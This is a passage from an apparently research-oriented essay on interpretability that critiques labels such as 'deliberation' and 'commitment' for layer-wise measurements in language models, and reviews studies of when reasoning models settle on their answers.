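Each rate has its own term, so slowing one process adds nearly the same delay however fast the other runs. Suppose the misspelling lowers a from 0.10 to 0.08 and the rival lowers b from 0.50 to 0.25. Solving the two equations exactly gives layer 18.3 with neither change, 22.3 with the misspelling, 21.0 with the rival and 24.9 with both. If the two delays added perfectly, the last figure would be 25.0. A researcher with real data would almost certainly report two stages, although the two processes overlap throughout.

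Sternberg's method is also hard to apply to transformers, because it assumes that a slow stage delays the next one. If the weights that pick out a capital are in layer 20, they act at layer 20 whether or not the earlier layers have finished recognising the state. A model with strict stages at fixed layers might therefore give more wrong answers to a misspelt question without settling on an answer at a later layer. That would fit the finding that the answers to factual questions become readable at one particular layer in each model. The method suits looped models better, because they apply the same weights repeatedly, so those weights can act once their input is ready.

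### Names and measurements

Drew McDermott described a similar problem in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Researchers would call part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and readers, sometimes including the researchers, would take the name as a sign of what the part could do. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". He advised programmers to use a name like G0034 instead and then see whether they could convince anyone that the part understood. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics*, the phrase has come back into use in the past two years.

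Researchers who study layers are in a somewhat better position, since they usually measure something first and name it afterwards. But the name can still imply more than they measured, as in these four cases:

| Label | What the researchers measured | What the label adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model "deliberates" | Which option ranks highest after each layer, averaged over questions | That the model weighs reasons for the options |
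| The model "commits" | The layer where the final letter's average rank improves most | That later layers can no longer change the choice |
| The model "overthinks" | Accuracy that is higher in a middle layer than at the end | That the model goes on considering a question it has already answered |
| "Deep-thinking tokens" | Tokens for which the lens approaches the final output only in late layers | That the model puts more thought into these tokens |

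The second label is partly wrong for some of the models it describes. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy kept changing well after the supposed commitment layer. We know part of the mechanism for the third. A few attention heads copy false labels from the prompt, which doesn't require considering anything. The fourth may be right, but a prediction might also settle late only because the last layers have to convert a finished answer into the right token.

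Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, go further and measure something they associate with deliberation. They follow a model while it writes out a solution. For each token t and layer ℓ, they calculate how far the hidden state has moved since the previous token and how far it has moved since the previous layer:

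$$\Delta^{\mathrm{time}}_{t,\ell} = \lVert h_{t,\ell} - h_{t-1,\ell} \rVert, \qquad \Delta^{\mathrm{layer}}_{t,\ell} = \lVert h_{t,\ell} - h_{t,\ell-1} \rVert$$

They then average the first quantity over all tokens, giving more weight to layers where the second is large:

$$\mathrm{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_{t,\ell}\,\Delta^{\mathrm{time}}_{t,\ell}, \qquad w_{t,\ell} = \frac{e^{\Delta^{\mathrm{layer}}_{t,\ell}}}{\sum_{k} e^{\Delta^{\mathrm{layer}}_{t,k}}}$$

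Suppose a model has two layers. At one token, the movements between layers are 1 and 3, and the movements since the last token are 4 and 10. The weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so this token contributes about 9.3. Larger movements between layers make the weights very lopsided. If they are 20 and 30, the second layer gets more than 99.99% of the weight.

In models trained to reason in writing, correct solutions had higher scores than incorrect ones, especially in mathematics and science. The difference was much smaller in subjects such as history and law, and in models without that training. The score still distinguished correct from incorrect solutions among Qwen3-4B solutions of similar length, so it doesn't just reflect length.

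Calling the signal "deliberation" adds the claim that the large movements come from the model working something out, but they could also come from the text. The hidden states for "7", "=" and "so" probably lie further apart than those for three words in the middle of an ordinary sentence, and a correct solution might contain more such jumps. One could check this by running the model on the same solution with its calculations already supplied and seeing whether the score falls. Furuya and Tanimura describe the score as a descriptive statistic, which is a better name for it than "deliberation".

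Labels also tend to get stronger when findings are retold. Gurnee and colleagues write that a model with its J-space suppressed "struggles to perform more complex forms of internal reasoning". Anthropic writes in its public summary that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

McDermott's advice suggests replacing a term like "the deliberation stage" with a neutral one like "layers 20 to 32" and checking which predictions disappear. Without the word "workspace", we would lose the reason for testing gaps between words or asking a model to avoid an obvious answer. No tested prediction depends on using "deliberates" to describe changing ranks.

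### Written reasoning, where length can vary

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) uses "System 1" for models that return a decision after one forward pass or a few, and "System 2" for language models that write their answers token by token. By that definition, everything between a model's first and last layers is System 1. Someone who finds deliberation in the late layers is applying the same theory, but dividing the two systems within a single forward pass, which Roitman treats as one fast step.

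*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) treats the human mind as something like a language model and separates intuition from deliberation in the same place as Roitman. An intuitive response is a short continuation, and deliberation is a long chain of thought from the same network. For the bat-and-ball question, "10 cents" is the likely immediate continuation, while "5 cents" comes at the end of a chain that sets up two equations. Rehearsing digits interferes with deliberation by repeatedly interrupting the chain. In this theory, people sense that their first answer is wrong when the network gives substantial probability to two incompatible answers at once.

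This comparison fits the definition of deliberation much better than one based on layers. A model can write a long chain of thought, a short one or none. The chain holds intermediate results for later use, as working memory does, and a user can cut it short. But Leibo and colleagues don't assume that a longer chain is better. A person whose politics favour one conclusion may use extra reasoning steps to explain away the evidence against it.

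Nor does a long chain always change the verdict. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, a paper from April 2026, interrupted models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer at once. If A₀ is the answer before any reasoning and Aᵢ the answer after sentence i, the last change comes at

$$t^* = \max\{\, i : A_i \ne A_{i+1} \,\}$$

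This works like a lens applied at successive points in the text instead of at successive layers. Its clear advantage is that each answer comes from the complete model, so there is no risk of reading a middle layer in the wrong coordinates.

Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. The tasks differed enormously, however:

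| Task for Qwen3-4B | Questions on which the answer never changed | Changes per question | Share of the reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98% | 0.2 | 41% |
| Multiple choice | 59% | 3.6 | 36% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 0.9 | 65% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 19% | 7.2 | 43% |

"Decide early and explain later" is a fair description of how the model chose tools but a poor one of how it answered mathematics questions, where four in five answers changed at least once. With its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-OSS-20B kept its first answer on only 10% of the mathematics questions.

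The last column is also weaker evidence of early decisions than it seems. After Datta and colleagues filtered out the many changes that soon reversed, the multiple-choice and mathematics questions on which the answer changed had about two changes each. If two changes fall at random points in a text, a third of the text comes after the second on average. The actual shares were 43% for multiple choice and 52% for mathematics, so the last change does tend to come earlier than it would by chance, but not by much for multiple choice. The questions on which the answer never changed are better evidence, because the model could already give its final answer without writing any reasoning.

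After its answer stops changing, a model may still be checking its work rather than just explaining the answer, and would have changed the answer if it had found a mistake. Datta and colleagues tested this indirectly by training a probe to predict when the answer would no longer change, and stopping the model at that point. Cutting about 500 tokens per question lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by less than 2%. Cutting 1,000 tokens on the mathematics questions lowered it by about 4%, so the model still needed the omitted text to answer some of them correctly.
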